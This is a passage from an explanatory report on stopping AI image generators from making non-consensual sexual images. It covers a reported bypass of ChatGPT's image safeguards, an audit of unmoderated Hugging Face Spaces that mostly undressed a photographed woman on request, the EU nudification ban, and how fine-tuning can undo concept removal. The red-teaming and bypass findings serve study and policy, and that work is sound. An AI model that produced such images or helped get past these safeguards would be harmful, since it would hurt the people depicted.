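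In February 2026, Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* reported that outside testers had got past ChatGPT's safeguards and obtained sexualised images of real and fictitious people. Such a bypass is slightly more informative than a refusal because it shows that the generator can still produce these images. It doesn't show whether the owner ever tried to remove that ability, since edited models also produce removed content in response to some hostile prompts.

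### Hosted models with almost no safeguards

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, also lets people publish small web apps called Spaces that run those models for anyone who opens the page. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), written for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examines these apps.

They first identified the nine models behind the most relevant image-editing Spaces and asked each to undress a fictional woman in a picture generated by another AI model. The request was a single, undisguised sentence, and seven of the nine complied.

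In a separate part of the study, Bouchaud and Semenzin looked for moderation in up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 tasks. They had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 percent showed any sign of checking their output, mostly with the image filter that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022, and none checked the prompts or photographs that users sent.

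The 3 percent is not a share of the nine models, although news reports put the two figures side by side. The audit covered only the app's own code, so it would miss a model whose developer had suppressed nudity in the weights, or a check on another company's server. The test of the nine models partly fills this gap because it showed that any safeguards on seven of them did not work.

The researchers also published their own image-editing Spaces, which returned an error message instead of a picture, and recorded what people asked for. In one week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests. Of these, 73 percent were sexual, and most of the sexual requests were to undress or sexualise a person in the photograph. About 53 concerned a minor.

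Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73 percent a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces as sexual. It could also be too high, because every request failed. Someone who wanted a sexual image might have tried several wordings and been counted each time, while someone who wanted to remove a background might have gone straight to another app. Either way, hundreds of such requests in a week to a few unadvertised pages indicate considerable demand.

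A model's developer could have prevented these results by suppressing the content before release, as Black Forest Labs reports doing. A Space's author holds the weights and could also have prevented them by editing the weights or adding a filter. The author would not have to build the filter, because Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* describes a small free classifier that scores image-editing prompts for the risk of non-consensual intimate images.

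Hugging Face itself could check what it hosts. A week after the study appeared, an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce such images. The group ran it on Spaces and found the approach technically feasible. In a letter of 30 July, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face what review it had carried out before such tools became public.

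Visitors to a Space can only send a prompt and a photograph, so an edit to the weights would be as hard for them to undo as one in ChatGPT. But they could open another Space, and a determined visitor could download the original model. Editing the model in one app therefore prevents abuse of that app, but some of the abuse moves elsewhere.

### Whom the EU ban obliges to act

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which produce sexual images of people without their consent. The European Parliament gave the amendment its final approval on 16 June. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban applies to AI systems on the EU market that are designed to create such images or lack reasonable safeguards against creating them. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

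The rule about safeguards matters most for general image generators. OpenAI and Google did not design their services to undress people, but they must still take reasonable steps to prevent it if they offer the services in the EU. The ban, as Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it, does not prescribe a technique. A company could presumably comply with filters alone, so the law gives the owner of a closed model no particular reason to edit its weights.

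The developer of a Hugging Face Space is in a more difficult position. An image editor that anyone in Europe can open, and that undresses people on request without any checks, looks very much like a system without reasonable safeguards. Stan writes that the ban will miss the point because the tools are on Hugging Face and need not be apps. But a Space works like an app for the person using it. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the ban a step forward, though they think its wording may be too narrow.

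The ban's requirements for a company that only publishes weights are less clear. The ban applies to AI systems, while the AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the training summary for FLUX 3. A publisher could argue that weights become a system only when someone builds an app around them. Hugging Face's responsibility for apps that others publish on its site is also unclear. Regulators or courts will have to settle both questions, and Bouchaud and Semenzin state that they draw no legal conclusions about Hugging Face.

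If the ban applies to publishers of weights, they have much more reason than OpenAI to use concept removal. Users can easily leave out a filter that comes with the download, as they could with Stable Diffusion, so the publisher would need a safeguard inside the model. A regulator might reasonably ask whether the removal survives ordinary fine-tuning, which the tests of FLUX.2 did not measure.

The ban also applies to people who use such systems to create intimate images of real people, according to Bouchaud and Semenzin. A separate 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalize producing such material and then making it public. These rules may be the only real constraint on someone who runs an unedited model at home, since no company can refuse the request.

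### Who can edit a model and who can undo the edit

Removing a concept from an image generator and undoing the removal both require access to the model's weights. If a company publishes the weights, a researcher or a small firm can edit the model to stop it generating nudity without asking permission, but any user can retrain the edited model or go back to the original. If the company keeps the weights private, nobody outside it can remove a concept or undo a removal.

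Outsiders can therefore edit mainly those models whose users can reverse the edit. Edits made by the owner of a closed model are the hardest for users to reverse. Zhang and colleagues' claim about proprietary models covers only edits by outsiders.

A downloadable model run on a server is a useful exception to this pattern. The firm with the children's drawing app could not change the closed service it was using, but it could download FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, whose licence allows commercial use, remove whatever it considers unsuitable and run the edited model itself. The firm would then have white-box access while the children had only black-box access, so its edit would be about as safe from them as one by OpenAI.

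This would require extra hardware and work from the firm. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, the base version of the model needs about 13 GB of graphics memory, which a good consumer card has, but an app with many users needs many such cards. The firm would also have to adapt a removal method, since the published tests on FLUX mostly cover Flux.1 and FLUX.2 has different text encoders. It would still want to filter the finished images.

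Fine-tuning can undo an edit even when a model's weights are private. A company that licenses FLUX weights, or a customer of a tuning service, might accidentally bring back a suppressed concept by training the model further. OpenAI avoids this problem for now with the detailed-work version of its newest generator, whose model page lists fine-tuning as unsupported, according to TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026).

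Even a removal that nobody can undo has a limited effect while other models can generate the same images. In Cinder's tests, the rival downloadable models had more than ten times as many vulnerabilities as FLUX.2, so a person who wants abusive images has little reason to retrain FLUX. The suppression mainly keeps Black Forest Labs from making the problem worse with a better model. It also protects people who might otherwise get such images by accident.

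Existing copies can also remain in circulation after a platform bans them. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face after another platform, Civitai, banned them. Users had made these models, which recreate the likeness of real people, for non-consensual sexual content.

Keeping the weights private makes a removal last but also makes it hard to check. Anyone can download FLUX.2, train it on a few pictures of a dog and count how many forbidden images return, which would answer the question Black Forest Labs left open. If OpenAI removed a concept from ChatGPT Images, outsiders could test only the complete service, where a good removal looks almost the same as a good filter.
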